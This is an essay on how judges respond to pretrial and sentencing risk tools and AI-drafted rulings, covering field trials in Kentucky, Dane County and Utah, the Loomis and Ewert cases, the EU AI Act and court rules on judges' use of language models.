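Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, used this change to separate the effect of a recommendation from the effect of a prediction. Most studies can't separate them because courts usually introduce both at once. She examined about 131,000 bail decisions from March 2011 to June 2013. The same law required police to issue citations instead of making arrests for many minor offences, so she left those offences out to keep the mix of cases from changing.

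Before the law, judges did not require money bail from about 31% of people with a low or moderate risk. Afterwards, that share rose by about 15 percentage points relative to the high-risk group, whose treatment hardly changed. This overstates the effect of the recommendation alone, because the law also required judges to consider the risk level, which some had presumably been ignoring.

To deal with this, Albright compared people just below the cut-off with people just above it. Before the law, people who scored 13 were already 6.5 percentage points more likely to avoid money bail than people who scored 14. Judges heard that their risk was "moderate" instead of "high", and fewer of them had a felony conviction. After the law, the gap was 12.7 percentage points, so the recommendation seems to have added about 6.2. Albright estimates that judges had already been using the risk levels in about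 80% of cases. Allowing for the other 20%, the effect of the recommendation alone was between 4.6 and 6.2 percentage points. Since only 16% of the people who scored 14 avoided money bail, that is an increase of 30% to 40%.

The advice therefore influenced the judges, but they often departed from it. Even after the law, they required money bail or refused release in roughly half of the cases where the state recommended release without money bail.

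It is less clear that the law kept many people out of jail. Stevenson (2018) had already studied the law's overall effect, and Hochstedler Webb and colleagues list her article among studies that didn't find the expected reductions in pretrial detention. In another study they cite, by Sloan and colleagues (2023), detention fell at first but the reduction shrank after a few months. These results don't necessarily contradict Albright's, because she measured what judges ordered in the first bail decision, and some people who avoided money bail would have paid it and gone home anyway.

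### Who gets the blame

It is odd that the recommendation had any effect on judges who already knew the risk level, because it followed automatically from that level. Albright's explanation, like the one Stevenson and Doleac suggest for Virginia, is that it changed who would get the blame if a released person committed a crime. In Albright's model, a judge sets money bail when:

chance of misconduct if released × blame for releasing him > chance that bail keeps him in jail × cost to the judge of jailing him

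Suppose a man has a 20% risk of misconduct and a 50% chance of staying in jail if the judge sets bail. If the judge considers being blamed for his misconduct five times as bad as jailing him, the risk of blame has a weight of 0.2 × 5 = 1 and the risk of jailing him has a weight of 0.5 × 1 = 0.5, so she sets bail. If a law recommends release, she can share the blame with the people who wrote it. If the blame is now only twice as bad as jailing him, its weight falls to 0.2 × 2 = 0.4, so she releases him even though his risk is still 20%.

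Albright gives examples from elsewhere. After New York changed its bail laws, judges routinely said in court that they were releasing people only because the law forced them to. A district attorney in Milwaukee faced calls for his removal over the low bail set for a man who went on to kill, partly because the bail didn't match the man's risk assessment. So a lenient official may face less blame if the advice was to release, and more if it was to be strict. Albright also cites a finding by Angelova, Dobbie and Yang that judges became harsher after police arrested an unrelated local defendant for a violent crime.

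This explanation is plausible, but Albright claims only that her results are consistent with it. Judges may instead have thought they should do what the legislature wanted. They may also have learned something new from the recommendation. A judge who is told that a risk is "moderate" doesn't know whether it is 10% or 40%, and she might conclude from the recommendation that it is low enough for release.

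There is some evidence against the second of these possibilities. Albright looked separately at people charged with a misdemeanor who had no points, whom any judge would recognise as a low risk. Before the law, judges required no money from 66% of them, and this share also rose by about 15 percentage points afterwards. The recommendation can't have taught the judges much about these people. But this result doesn't show whether judges were avoiding blame or obeying the legislature.

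The people who set the cut-off have a lot of influence. Kentucky's legislature chose a cut-off that gave 90% of cases a recommendation of release without money bail. To match what judges were already doing, the legislature would have had to recommend this only for scores below 4. If it had chosen a cut-off of 2, the same predictions would have signalled that judges should set money bail more often than before.

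Something similar seems to have happened in immigration detention. Hausman (2024), whom Albright cites, found that release rates at US Immigration and Customs Enforcement fell by 50% after the agency removed release recommendations from its risk tool. The agency changed the tool's predictions at the same time, so it isn't clear how much of the fall was due to removing the recommendations.

### One judge in Dane County

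A randomised trial is a better test, because chance determines which cases come with advice. Imai, Jiang and colleagues (2020), in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*, describe what they believe was the first such trial of a risk score in a real criminal court. It ran in Dane County, Wisconsin, from mid-2017 to the end of 2019. A clerk numbered the cases as they came in, and the judge received a printout only for even-numbered cases. The printout showed the PSA scores, the facts behind them and the recommendation from the county's table.

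In every case the judge also had the arresting officer's affidavit. The defence lawyer sometimes told the judge about the defendant's job, family and length of time in the area, and the prosecutor sometimes added details about the arrest or the criminal record.

The first analysis covered 1,891 people. The table shows the judge's decisions.

| Decision | Without the PSA | With the PSA |
|---|---|---|
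| Signature bond, with nothing to pay up front | 705 (75%) | 705 (74%) |
| Cash bail under $1,000 | 132 (14%) | 130 (14%) |
| Cash bail of $1,000 or more | 106 (11%) | 113 (12%) |

The printout made almost no difference to judges' decisions overall. A trial of this size could miss a change of about four percentage points in the use of signature bonds, but not a much larger one. The researchers found hints that the PSA made decisions more lenient for women and stricter for high-risk men. With the PSA, 84% of women got a signature bond, compared with 79% without it. For men, the figures were 72% and 74%. Differences this small could easily be due to chance. The PSA had no substantial effect on racial differences.

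According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, decisions matched the recommendation about 70% of the time when the PSA was available. The overall pattern of decisions was nearly the same without the PSA, so most of this agreement would probably have happened anyway.

*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and Huang, 2024) later examined whether the recommendations made the judge's cash bail decisions more accurate, and found that they didn't. A decision counted as a mistake if the judge set cash bail for someone who would have stayed out of trouble without it, or didn't set it for someone who went on to be arrested again. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi explain that the PSA alone did worse than the judge because it too often recommended cash bail for people who didn't need it. A judge in this court who deferred to the PSA would therefore have made worse decisions.

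The trial's main weakness is that it covers very few judges. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi refer to "judges", but Harvard Gazette's *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024) describes the results as one judge's track record. Nearly 2,000 cases are enough to measure quite precisely how one judge responds to advice, but another judge might always follow it or never read it. The judge also saw the PSA in about half of the cases and may have learned to guess what it would recommend in the rest. If so, the trial would underestimate the tool's effect.

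### Four counties in Utah

The Utah trial was about five times as large, with 9,855 cases from four counties. As in Dane County, chance determined whether the judge saw the PSA. But the Utah judges decided from an online file, without a hearing. The figures below are calculated from percentages that Imai and colleagues report. "Release" here means that the judge didn't require cash bail.

| | Judge did not see the PSA | Judge saw the PSA |
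|---|---|---|
| Released, when the PSA recommended release | 20% | 28% |
| Released, when the PSA did not recommend release | 15% | 16% |
| Decision matched the PSA's recommendation | 42% | 48% |
| New arrest within two years, all cases | 16% | 17% |

When the PSA recommended release, showing it to judges raised the release rate by 8 percentage points, or about 40%, which is close to the proportional increase in Kentucky. Judges still set cash bail for 72% of the people the tool recommended releasing. Agreement with the PSA is a poor measure of deference, because judges who hadn't seen it made the decision it recommended 42% of the time, compared with 48% for judges who had (third row).

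The two trials had different results, although both used the PSA. Without it, the Dane County judge gave 75% of defendants a signature bond, while the Utah judges released only 18%. The PSA's advice was therefore harsher than the Dane County judge's own decisions and much more lenient than the Utah judges' decisions. The Utah judges moved somewhat towards its advice, but the Dane County judge didn't move noticeably.

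The results from Utah and Dane County fit only half of Albright's theory. If advice to release protects a lenient judge from blame, releases should rise, as they did in Utah. But if harsh advice exposes a lenient judge to more blame, the Dane County judge should have set cash bail more often. That judge may worry less about blame than others do. The difference may also arise because the Dane County judge could listen to lawyers on both sides, whereas the Utah judges had only the file, so the PSA was a larger part of what they knew.

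It is hard to say whether the advice improved decisions in Utah. The rate of new arrests was about one percentage point higher in the group where judges saw the PSA, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Imai and colleagues find that the case for showing judges the PSA generally gets stronger the more harmful one considers cash bail, because judges who see it set cash bail less often. Someone who thinks cash bail does little harm might reasonably see no benefit.

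The Utah results also have limits. The trial covered only four counties in one state, so its sample of judges was narrow, however many cases they decided. It left out people whose out-of-state records the software couldn't read. It assigned defendants rather than judges to the two groups, so a judge could remember what she had learned from one person's PSA when she decided a similar case without one. The results may not apply to courts where the judge holds a hearing.

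### How much judges differ

Averages hide large differences between judges. *What Happens When Judges Follow the Recommendations of Pretrial Detention Risk Assessment*, a study for RAND by Anwar, Engberg and colleagues (2024), found that when the tool recommended release, 15% of judges followed the advice less than 40% of the time, while 22% followed it more than 70% of the time. The judge's age, previous occupation and area all helped to predict who would follow it, but half of the variation was unrelated to anything the researchers knew about the judges.

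When judges departed from the advice, it was often because they gave more weight than the tool did to the defendant's criminal record and the seriousness of the charge. The tool had usually counted the record already, so a judge who raises the estimate of risk because of it may be counting it twice. Giving more weight to the charge looks like the "current offense bias" that Sunstein sees in the New York data.

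Anwar and colleagues found that judges who followed the tool's advice most often released more than three times as many defendants as those who followed it least often, but the reoffending rate was no different. Racial gaps in detention were also smaller among judges who followed the advice more often. They conclude that more people could be released without reducing public safety if reluctant judges followed the tool more often.

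This is encouraging, but it isn't a randomised trial of advice. The comparison is fair only if both groups of judges saw similar defendants, and they may not have, because a judge's area helped predict how often she followed the tool. Judges who follow advice to release may also be lenient people who would have released the same defendants without a tool. The study would then show that this group of judges could safely release more people, but not that the tool would persuade them to.

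In Prince William County, Virginia, judges detained far more people than the tool advised. The overall figures in the study by Hochstedler Webb and colleagues imply that the county's 17 judicial officers detained at least 45% of the people the tool recommended releasing.

Research on courts that have adopted these tools suggests modest benefits. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a review by Viljoen and colleagues (2019) that combined 22 observational studies. The odds of incarceration were 37% lower when courts used a tool, and the odds of reoffending were 15% lower. If a court had been locking up half of its defendants, a 37% reduction in the odds would mean locking up about 39% of them. But more than half of the studies had a serious risk of bias, so these estimates deserve less trust than the results of the trials.

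Stevenson and Doleac found that the effect of Virginia's sentencing tool on judges weakened over time. This counts against the idea that judges gradually stop thinking for themselves, although they may only have lost interest in that particular tool.

### When judges know better

A judge may be right to override the PSA, because she may know something it leaves out, such as a threat. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2025) studied whether judges' overrides made decisions better or worse. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, the study used the chance assignment of cases to 62 judges and found that some judges did better than the algorithm's recommendations.

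The researchers then looked for what these judges had noticed. They collected details from case reports that weren't in the original data, such as homelessness, an address in another state, aggravating circumstances and the advice of a pretrial officer. Adding these details to a statistical model improved its predictions of decisions by the judges who outperformed the algorithm, but worsened its predictions for the other judges.

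The more successful judges were significantly less likely to release people when there were aggravating circumstances or a charge of violence against an adult. The less successful judges were significantly more likely to jail people with an address in another state, although this didn't predict misconduct especially well. The mistake is understandable, because an out-of-state address seems like an obvious reason to worry that someone won't return, and Kentucky's checklist added points for people without a verified local address.

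These patterns are tentative because there were only 62 judges, but they suggest that the effect of adding human judgment to a tool depends on the judge. Two judges may both override the tool because of something in the file, and one may be right more often because she relies on more relevant facts.

In Utah, people given cash bail were arrested again more often than people who were released. Among people whom the PSA recommended releasing, and whose judge hadn't seen it, 14.0% of those given cash bail were arrested again, compared with 9.8% of those released. Among people whom it didn't recommend releasing, the figures were 23.1% for cash bail and 17.4% for release. Judges may have spotted real differences in risk in the officer's account, but cash bail may also have caused some of the arrests.

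### Who gets the benefit of an override

Overrides can also be unfair even when the tool's advice is even-handed. Suppose a tool recommends release for 100 Black and 100 white defendants with the same risks. If the judge detains 50 of the Black defendants and 35 of the white ones, she has created a racial gap that wasn't in the advice and that an audit of the tool would miss.

Hochstedler Webb and colleagues cite Copp and colleagues (2022) and Bahl and colleagues (2023), who found that overrides more often favoured white defendants and went against Black and Latino defendants. They also cite Skeem, Scurich and Monahan (2020), on how judges sentence relatively poor defendants, as part of growing evidence that risk assessment mainly benefits people who are white and better off. These findings agree with RAND's finding that racial gaps shrink when judges follow the tool more often, and with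 the longer sentences that Black offenders in Virginia received at the same risk score.

The evidence is mixed, since the Dane County trial found no substantial racial effect. A judge may also override a recommendation because of information that differs between groups for reasons other than prejudice. For example, one defendant's lawyer may have had time to find the defendant's employer. This would still be unfair to a defendant whose lawyer had no time, but training judges about bias wouldn't solve it.

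### Experiments outside the courtroom

Researchers can control the advice more closely in a laboratory than in a court. In an experiment by Grgić-Hlača and colleagues (2019), summarised by Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, people changed their predictions in only 7% of cases after seeing an algorithm's advice. In many of the other cases, their predictions presumably matched the advice already. People may also be reluctant to drop an answer they have just given, whereas a judge usually sees a risk score before she decides.

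Green and Chen (2019) compared people who received an algorithm's advice with people who didn't. Those with the advice made more accurate predictions and fewer false positives for both Black and white defendants, though its effects differed by race when the defendant was high risk. They were still much less accurate than the algorithm and would have done better to copy it. People using an AI lie detector in an experiment by Loconte and colleagues also got some benefit from an accurate system but lost much of it by disagreeing with it.

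We can learn little from these experiments about what an experienced judge would do. Participants don't have to face the defendant, explain themselves in public or worry about the next election. They are also asked only to predict, so there is no room for mercy or for views about what someone deserves.

The best evidence that real judges follow mistaken advice comes from sentencing guidelines, an older and simpler tool. Bushway, Owens and Piehl (2012), cited by Albright, studied cases in which someone had miscalculated the recommended sentence. Errors in either direction affected the sentence the judge imposed. The judges could have redone the calculation, but at least some of them evidently relied on the number they were given. Override rates alone could fail to reveal this, because a judge may reject the advice in many cases and still overlook a clerical error in others.

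### Advice written in prose

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that there is no sign in the research that judges rely too heavily on risk instruments. This is a fair reading of studies of checklists and short recommendations. It would be risky to extend it to a language model that reads the file and writes a reasoned draft, because the draft would lack several of the features that make a checklist easy to reject.

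A judge knows that the PSA doesn't take the affidavit into account, so she always has good reason to think she knows more about the case than the score reflects. A language model may have processed the whole file, perhaps more thoroughly than she has read it. If its draft doesn't mention the threat in the kitchen, she may assume that the file doesn't either.

Disagreeing with a written draft also takes more work. In Kentucky a judge could reject the recommendation in two words over the phone. A judge who rejects a six-page draft has to find the flaw and then write her own reasons, perhaps with forty other files waiting. If she accepts the draft, the reasons are already written. She can check a PSA score in a few minutes with the published tables, but to check a summary of a hundred pages properly she has to read all hundred, which the summary was supposed to make unnecessary.

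A written argument can also change what a judge notices. A score of 4 includes no interpretation of the broken window, but a draft might describe the man's story about his cousin as "unsupported", and she could read the rest of the file with that word in mind. She might sincerely believe she had reached the conclusion herself, so asking judges whether they feel influenced wouldn't reveal much.

Judges may still notice bad reasoning in an AI's draft. They spend their careers reading arguments from people who want something, and most of them are probably harder to impress with good prose than the average reader. A draft that links each claim to a page also lets a judge check the claims, which she can't do with a bare number.

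If she doesn't notice, the outcome depends on how good the model is. In the Dane County data, Ben-Michael and colleagues found that a language model deciding alone was less accurate than the judge, as was the PSA. Newer models may do better, but the result shows that a system can write fluently about a case and still be worse than the judge at deciding whether the defendant needs bail.

Courts' tests of these tools may not reveal how much the tools sway judges. The Los Angeles court said it was trying its drafting tool on motions that judges had already decided. This can show whether a draft is accurate, but not how much it would have influenced a judge who was still deciding. A better test would give judges realistic mock files, some with a draft and some without, and put deliberate mistakes in some of the drafts. For example, a draft might say that a defendant missed two court dates when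 the record shows one. If judges with the faulty draft repeated the mistake much more often than judges who had only the file, that would be automation bias, even if the same judges rejected many of the drafts they saw.

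## What does the law allow and require?

American law generally lets judges consider risk scores at sentencing, and some states require it. In 2016 Kentucky required sentencing judges to consider a defendant's risk assessment, and Washington required it whenever a report was available, while Indiana's supreme court had only encouraged the practice. These examples come from *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), the best-known ruling on the subject, in which the Supreme Court of Wisconsin had to decide whether a judge may consider a score whose formula is a trade secret.

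### Eric Loomis's sentence

Prosecutors in La Crosse, Wisconsin, believed that Eric Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. Loomis said he had only driven it afterwards. He pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, trying to flee a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. Prosecutors dropped the other three charges on the understanding that the judge could still take them into account.

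The report for Loomis's sentencing included COMPAS scores, which rated him high risk on all three scales. It warned that the scores weren't meant to determine how severe a sentence should be, or whether someone went to prison. The prosecutor still cited them as a factor in the sentence. The judge refused probation because of the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history (including his record under supervision) and the results of the risk tools. The sentences added up to six years in prison and five under supervision, out of a possible seventeen and a half years.

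Loomis asked for a new sentencing hearing, arguing that the use of the scores had violated his right to due process, the constitutional guarantee of a fair procedure. He lost, with no judge dissenting, and in 2017 the US Supreme Court declined to hear the case.

### A formula that neither side could see

Loomis's main complaint was that he couldn't challenge a score without knowing how the company calculated it. He compared his case with *Gardner v. Florida* (1977), in which a judge imposed a death sentence partly because of a confidential report that the defence never saw.

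The Wisconsin justices thought the comparison was imperfect because Loomis had the same copy of the scores as the sentencing judge. It came with a list of 21 questions and answers about his past, such as how many times police had arrested him (12), and he could have corrected any mistakes. He could also have argued that other facts showed the scores were wrong.

Checking the answers on the form lets a defendant catch a wrong answer but not a bad formula. Loomis could have confirmed that all twelve arrests were his, but he had no way of finding out whether COMPAS gave too much weight to old arrests.

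A judge can sometimes use a tool sensibly without knowing how it works, just as people trust a digital thermometer because somebody has tested it. Secrecy would matter less if COMPAS had a good record with similar defendants. But Loomis's judge didn't have the formula, and Wisconsin hadn't completed a study of how well COMPAS worked for the state's own population. Results elsewhere were mixed. New York's study was favourable, but a 2007 study for California's prison department found no sound evidence that COMPAS predicted reoffending by the state's prisoners. A 2010 follow-up found that its general scale met the usual standard but its violence scale didn't.

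Even if a risk score has a good track record, a judge who can't see how it is calculated may count the same evidence twice. The judge later explained that he had used the scores to corroborate his own findings, but COMPAS bases its risk scores largely on criminal history, which he had already considered. A judge using the PSA could look up the points and allow for the overlap, whereas with COMPAS both the judge and a defence lawyer who wants to warn her about it can only guess how large it is. So a judge can give rough weight to a secret score that researchers have tested on similar people, but she can't properly combine it with the rest of the file.

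Justice Shirley Abrahamson, who agreed with the result, wrote that the court had repeatedly asked both sides' lawyers how COMPAS worked and got few answers. COMPAS's maker had asked to file a brief, but the court refused over her objection. She would have required judges to discuss a tool's strengths, weaknesses and relevance on the record. She also cited a 2014 study in which a model using only sex, age, age at first arrest and number of arrests did as well as COMPAS. If that is right, courts may be able to get the same accuracy without using a secret tool.

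### Group data and sex

Loomis also argued that a score based on group data denied him an individual sentence. Wisconsin's corrections department had itself said that a young, unemployed person who was first arrested early in life and has failed on supervision will get a medium or high score for violence, even if he has never been violent. The court accepted that a sentence determined by such a score could be open to challenge, but it thought that a score considered alongside other facts could help a judge fit the sentence to the person. The department expected its staff to disagree with the tool in about 10% of cases, and the court expected judges to use similar discretion.

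The objection to group data would rule out too much if judges took it literally. A judge who expects a man to fail on parole because he has failed five times before is also generalising from other people. But unlike the formula, she can revise her prediction when she hears why he failed.

Loomis's last argument was that COMPAS took account of his sex. He thought it might treat being male as a risk factor, while the state thought it scored everyone the same way and then compared men with men and women with women. The court decided that using sex made the scores more accurate and that Loomis hadn't shown that the judge relied on his sex. The Broward County figures support the point about accuracy, since women rated high risk there reoffended less often than men with the same rating.

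But accuracy may not be enough under the Constitution's separate guarantee of equal protection. In *Craig v. Boren* (1976), the US Supreme Court struck down an Oklahoma law that let women buy weak beer at 18 and men only at 21, although the state had statistics supporting the distinction. Loomis didn't make an equal protection claim, so the Wisconsin court didn't have to decide the issue.

### Considering a score without relying on it

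The court allowed judges to consider COMPAS scores when choosing low-risk people to divert from prison, assessing whether someone could be supervised safely in the community, or setting the conditions of supervision. A judge may not use the scores to decide whether someone goes to prison or how severe the sentence is, or treat them as the deciding factor in whether supervision would be safe. The judge must explain which other factors independently support the sentence.

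These rules are hard to apply separately. Someone who can't safely live in the community will usually go to prison, so a score that influences the judgment about safety also influences the decision about prison. Loomis's judge had named the risk tools as one reason for refusing probation. The Supreme Court of Wisconsin upheld the sentence largely because he said afterwards that it would have been the same without them. He may have been right, but people often misjudge what influenced them, and he had an interest in defending his own sentence.

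Chief Justice Patience Roggensack wrote separately to stress that judges may consider COMPAS but may not rely on it. Citing a dictionary, she explained that considering a score means weighing it along with other factors, while relying on it means depending on it. This distinction is clear enough when the other reasons are overwhelming, but in a close case any factor the judge weighs could change the sentence, which would then depend on that factor. Perhaps the most workable reading is that the other reasons must be enough to justify the sentence on their own. A judge then couldn't imprison a man purely because of his score, but could still use the score to choose between two defensible sentences.

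The court also ordered that any sentencing report with COMPAS scores must list these limits and warn the judge that:

- the company has used its trade-secret claim to avoid disclosing how it weighs the factors;
- the scores can identify high-risk groups but not a particular high-risk person;
- some studies have questioned whether the tool rates too many minority offenders as high risk;
- it compares people with a national sample, and no study has confirmed that it works for Wisconsin's population;
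- corrections officials were its intended users, for decisions on treatment, supervision and parole.

The court expected officials to update this wording as new research came out. The warnings may make a judge more careful, but they don't help her work out how much to discount a score. She would learn more about racial disparities from the false positive rates in Broward County, which were about twice as high for Black defendants as for white ones.

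The ruling binds only Wisconsin's courts. It also doesn't settle what a judge may do with a risk score at a bail hearing, because Loomis challenged only the use of scores at sentencing.

### Canada's duty to check

The lack of a local study led to a warning on a form in Wisconsin, while a similar gap in Canada led to a ruling that the prison service had broken the law.

Jeffrey Ewert, who is Métis (one of Canada's Indigenous peoples), was serving two life sentences for murder and attempted murder. The Correctional Service of Canada used psychological and statistical tools to help decide his security level, whether he could leave prison under escort, and whether to recommend parole. He challenged five tools that researchers had developed and tested mostly on non-Indigenous people. The trial judge believed an expert who said the tools probably worked somewhat differently for Indigenous people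 but couldn't say whether the difference was trivial or serious.

Canadian law requires the Correctional Service of Canada to take "all reasonable steps" to make sure that the information it uses about offenders is accurate. In *Ewert v. Canada* (2018), seven of the nine Supreme Court judges held that Ewert, an Indigenous prisoner, didn't have to show that the service's risk-assessment tools were likely to give false results. An appeal court had ruled against him because he hadn't shown this. The service had known since 2000 of concerns that the tools might work differently for Indigenous offenders, and it could have studied the question, but it kept using the tools without doing so. To continue using them, it had at least to find out whether there was a difference, and depending on the answer it might have to stop.

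It makes sense to put this burden on the prison service, because a prisoner can't test a tool on thousands of other people and the service has their records. The two dissenting judges thought that "information" meant facts such as someone's age or criminal record, so the service only had to write the test scores down correctly. On that reading, the service could comply even if the scores were meaningless.

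Ewert's constitutional claims failed, partly because there was no evidence that the tools overestimated the risk from Indigenous offenders. The court declared only that the service had broken the law. According to a plain-language summary by Supreme Court of Canada staff, he would still have had to ask for a review of any particular decision. The duty comes from a statute about federal prisons, so it doesn't directly apply to judges who set bail or pass sentence.

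### What the EU bans

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, bans a few uses of AI and classes others as "high-risk", which imposes duties on both the developers and the users of those tools.

Article 5 of the EU AI Act bans AI systems that predict whether someone will commit a crime based solely on profiling them or assessing their personality. Profiling means using software to evaluate someone from their personal data. The ban does not cover systems that help people assess someone's involvement in a crime when objective, verifiable facts already link that person to it.

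The word "solely" makes the ban quite narrow. Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* says a practice must meet three conditions at once to be banned, which it calls a high threshold. The ban could well apply if police scored the man with the laptop bag from his age, address and personality before anyone had reported a broken window, but it probably doesn't once they have arrested him beside the car. The European Commission's *Law Enforcement*, a page of examples, describes a tool that scores young suspects in custody for their risk of reoffending. The Commission treats it as high-risk but lawful, because verifiable facts link the suspects to a crime.

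### Which tools are high-risk

The European Commission opened a consultation in May on its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026). The Commission's examples for police are in *Law Enforcement*, and those for judges are in *Administration of justice and democratic processes*. The table gives a selection of these examples, which show how the Commission interprets the Act, but the EU's courts could interpret it differently.

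| Tool | The Commission's view |
|---|---|
| Risk score for reoffending, used by a criminal court | High-risk |
| Risk score for victims of domestic violence, used by police | High-risk |
| Draft judgment, or a draft of the reasons | High-risk |
| Analysis of tiny facial expressions to judge a suspect's credibility | High-risk |
| Check of a judge's finished draft for factual questions it missed | Normally exempt, if it suggests no answers |
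| Timeline of the events documented in the evidence | Outside the high-risk class |
| Transcript of a hearing | Outside the high-risk class |

The exemptions for minor tasks don't cover risk scores, because the scores involve profiling. The Act regulates the facial-expression tool as high-risk rather than banning it, even though facial expressions are a very weak sign of lying.

Organising a file can be hard to distinguish from interpreting it. A timeline that left out a threat could influence a bail judge as much as a draft ruling could, but a court could use the software that produced it without the safeguards required for high-risk systems. If the software also summarised the key arguments, the European Commission might consider it high-risk.

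The Act may not cover some of the most common risk instruments. It applies to systems that infer from their input how to produce an output, and its preamble excludes systems that only carry out rules written by people. A court could argue that a points checklist like the PSA only carries out such rules, although its developers used statistics to choose the points.

### Oversight and explanations

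Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them properly. Those people must be able to remain aware of what the article calls automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output, and to disregard or reverse that output. Judges already have the power to reject advice. But a judge who is aware of automation bias may still not notice that a particular draft has misled her, and the article doesn't require anyone to measure how often judges follow wrong advice.

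Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation when a decision based on a high-risk system seriously affects them. They can ask about the system's role and the main elements of the decision, though EU or national law can restrict this right. Under such a rule, Loomis could have asked how the COMPAS scores contributed to the refusal of probation. He might have learned only what he already knew, that they "reinforced" the judge's view, and he wouldn't necessarily have been given the formula.

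Most of the Act's duties for these tools are not yet in force. The ban on predictions from profiling has applied since February 2025. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus, postponed the duties for high-risk systems in policing and justice from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 (see the law firm Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*).

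Some tools will have longer to comply, because the Act has a grace period for systems already on the market when the duties begin. Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026) lists a separate compliance rule for systems meant for public authorities. The 2024 version of the Act gave those systems until August 2030. A court that installs a tool in 2027 may therefore be able to use it for some time before the duties apply.

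### Rules for judges who use language models

Rules on judges' own use of language models mostly come from the courts. In 2025 California's Judicial Council, which makes rules for the state's courts, ordered every court that allows generative AI to adopt a policy on it. The policy must forbid users from entering confidential information into public AI systems and require them to check the output for errors.

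California's Rule 10.430 is binding, but it covers judges only when they are doing work other than deciding cases. For deciding cases, Standard 10.80 sets out what they "should" do, which in California's rules means it is only advice. The Los Angeles judges testing a drafting tool therefore have the least binding guidance for the work in which a mistake could do the most harm.

The judiciary of England and Wales published guidance on AI in December 2023 and has revised it since. Judges are personally responsible for anything produced in their name. In the guidance, the judiciary accepts that AI may be useful for summarising long documents, but advises against using it for legal research or analysis. Judges generally don't have to disclose how they prepared a judgment, so a defendant might never learn that software had summarised his case.

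In July 2025 the High Court of Kerala, in India, issued a much stricter policy for the state's district courts. Judges there may not use AI to reach any finding, order or judgment. They may use approved tools for some other tasks, but someone must check the results, and the court must record each use. These records would at least let an appeal court find out that software was involved, which it might not discover in England or California.

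### How much thought counts as deciding

All these rules leave the final decision to a human, but none defines how much a judge must read or think before the decision is really hers. Kentucky's judges made bail decisions in a few minutes over the phone, and the Utah judges decided from a file without a hearing, but in both places a human still made the decision.

In a 2023 case about the German credit-scoring company SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it, even when the lender formally makes the choice. The case concerned general data protection law, but a different EU law covers criminal cases. It is also no easier to tell whether a judge drew strongly on a score than whether she relied on it.

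Wisconsin courts look at the judge's reasons. This works fairly well when a tool gives only a score, because the judge has to find the other reasons for the sentence herself. But a language model can write those reasons too. If a model drafts a ruling that discusses the seriousness of the crime, the defendant's history and the need to protect the public, and the judge signs it after a minute's reading, the ruling will contain the independent reasons that *Loomis* requires. An appeal court couldn't tell from it that the judge hadn't thought of them. A record like Kerala's might show that she had used a tool, but not whether she had read the case file.

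## What should be left to the judge?

A judge can satisfy most of the rules that require a human decision by reading an AI's draft for a minute and signing it. A court that wants the judge to do more must decide how much weight the AI's advice should have and which parts of the work the judge should do herself.

### How much force the advice should have

The simplest answer is to leave the whole decision to the judge, without AI, at least when someone's liberty is at stake. The Center for Justice Innovation, an American non-profit, reports that a working group of criminal justice and technology leaders thought AI was so hard to manage that courts should keep it out of decisions that could drastically change a person's life. Mystal (2026), in *What Happens When 'Your Honor' Is a Robot?*, adds that companies own the models and hide how they work, so nobody can challenge the models' reasoning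 on appeal. He also expects the models to repeat the racism in past decisions.

But a judge without a score still has to predict whether a defendant will return to court, and the New York research suggests that many judges do this badly. In Utah, judges released more people when they saw advice to release, so banning that advice would probably have meant more cash bail. Mystal's complaint about secrecy doesn't apply to the PSA, because anyone can look up its points. A ban is easier to defend for recommendations from language models than for a published checklist.

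Most American courts instead show judges the advice and let them ignore it. The best argument for this is that the tool leaves out most of the case, and a judge who has heard the rest should be able to act on it. But judges' overrides often make decisions worse, though a minority of judges do make better decisions than the tool. The value of letting judges ignore the advice therefore depends on their reasons for doing so.

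That is an argument for making the advice binding unless the judge gives reasons. Having to write a reason makes her notice that she is departing from the advice, and it gives the defendant something specific to appeal against. Kentucky's law came close, but it accepted "flight risk" as a reason, and judges still departed from the advice in about half of cases. A stricter rule could require her to cite a fact that the tool hadn't counted, which would rule out a criminal record already in the score.

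Requiring judges to give reasons whenever they depart from a tool's advice does harm where the tool is worse than the judge, as it was in Dane County. A busy judge might follow bad advice to avoid the paperwork. Courts could reduce this risk by requiring reasons only when a judge is harsher than the advice. A judge could then reject overly strict advice without explanation, but would have to explain jailing someone against a recommendation to release. This also fits the legal preference for the least restrictive conditions.

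The most ambitious proposal is to release people with low scores automatically and hold a hearing before detaining anyone. Suppose a judge has two hours for 40 cases, or three minutes each. If 25 people with low scores are released without a hearing, she has eight minutes for each of the other 15. The court would also learn whether its rule works, because it would see which of the people it released came back to court.

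The man who threatened to kill his partner in their kitchen scored 2 and 2, so an automatic rule might send him home to her before anyone had read about the threat. A county could exclude charges of violence, or let a prosecutor ask for a hearing within a few hours. But then who gets a hearing would depend on the charge the officer chooses at booking, and a list of exclusions can grow until the rule covers hardly anyone. People without a low score would also wait in a cell, so the plan would need fast hearings. With those limits, automatic release looks sensible for people with low scores and minor, non-violent charges, but the case for using it more widely is much weaker.

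### A person who answers for the decision

All four arrangements require a human decision before a defendant is jailed. Chakravarti, a professor of government who studies juries, gave a reason for this in a 2026 article about AI and verdicts. She draws on the philosopher Brian Cantwell Smith, who thinks AI can calculate but judgment requires people to work out how their ideals apply to a particular situation and to face other people's views of what is at stake.

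Chakravarti's main example is doubt. A model's output can include a measure of its uncertainty, but jurors have to decide whether more discussion might resolve their doubt or the evidence isn't good enough. Chakravarti cites the legal scholar James Q. Whitman, who traced "reasonable doubt" to medieval Christians who were afraid to judge and punish because they thought that was God's work. She thinks jurors should still feel some of that unease, since it reminds them that they are responsible for what happens to the defendant.

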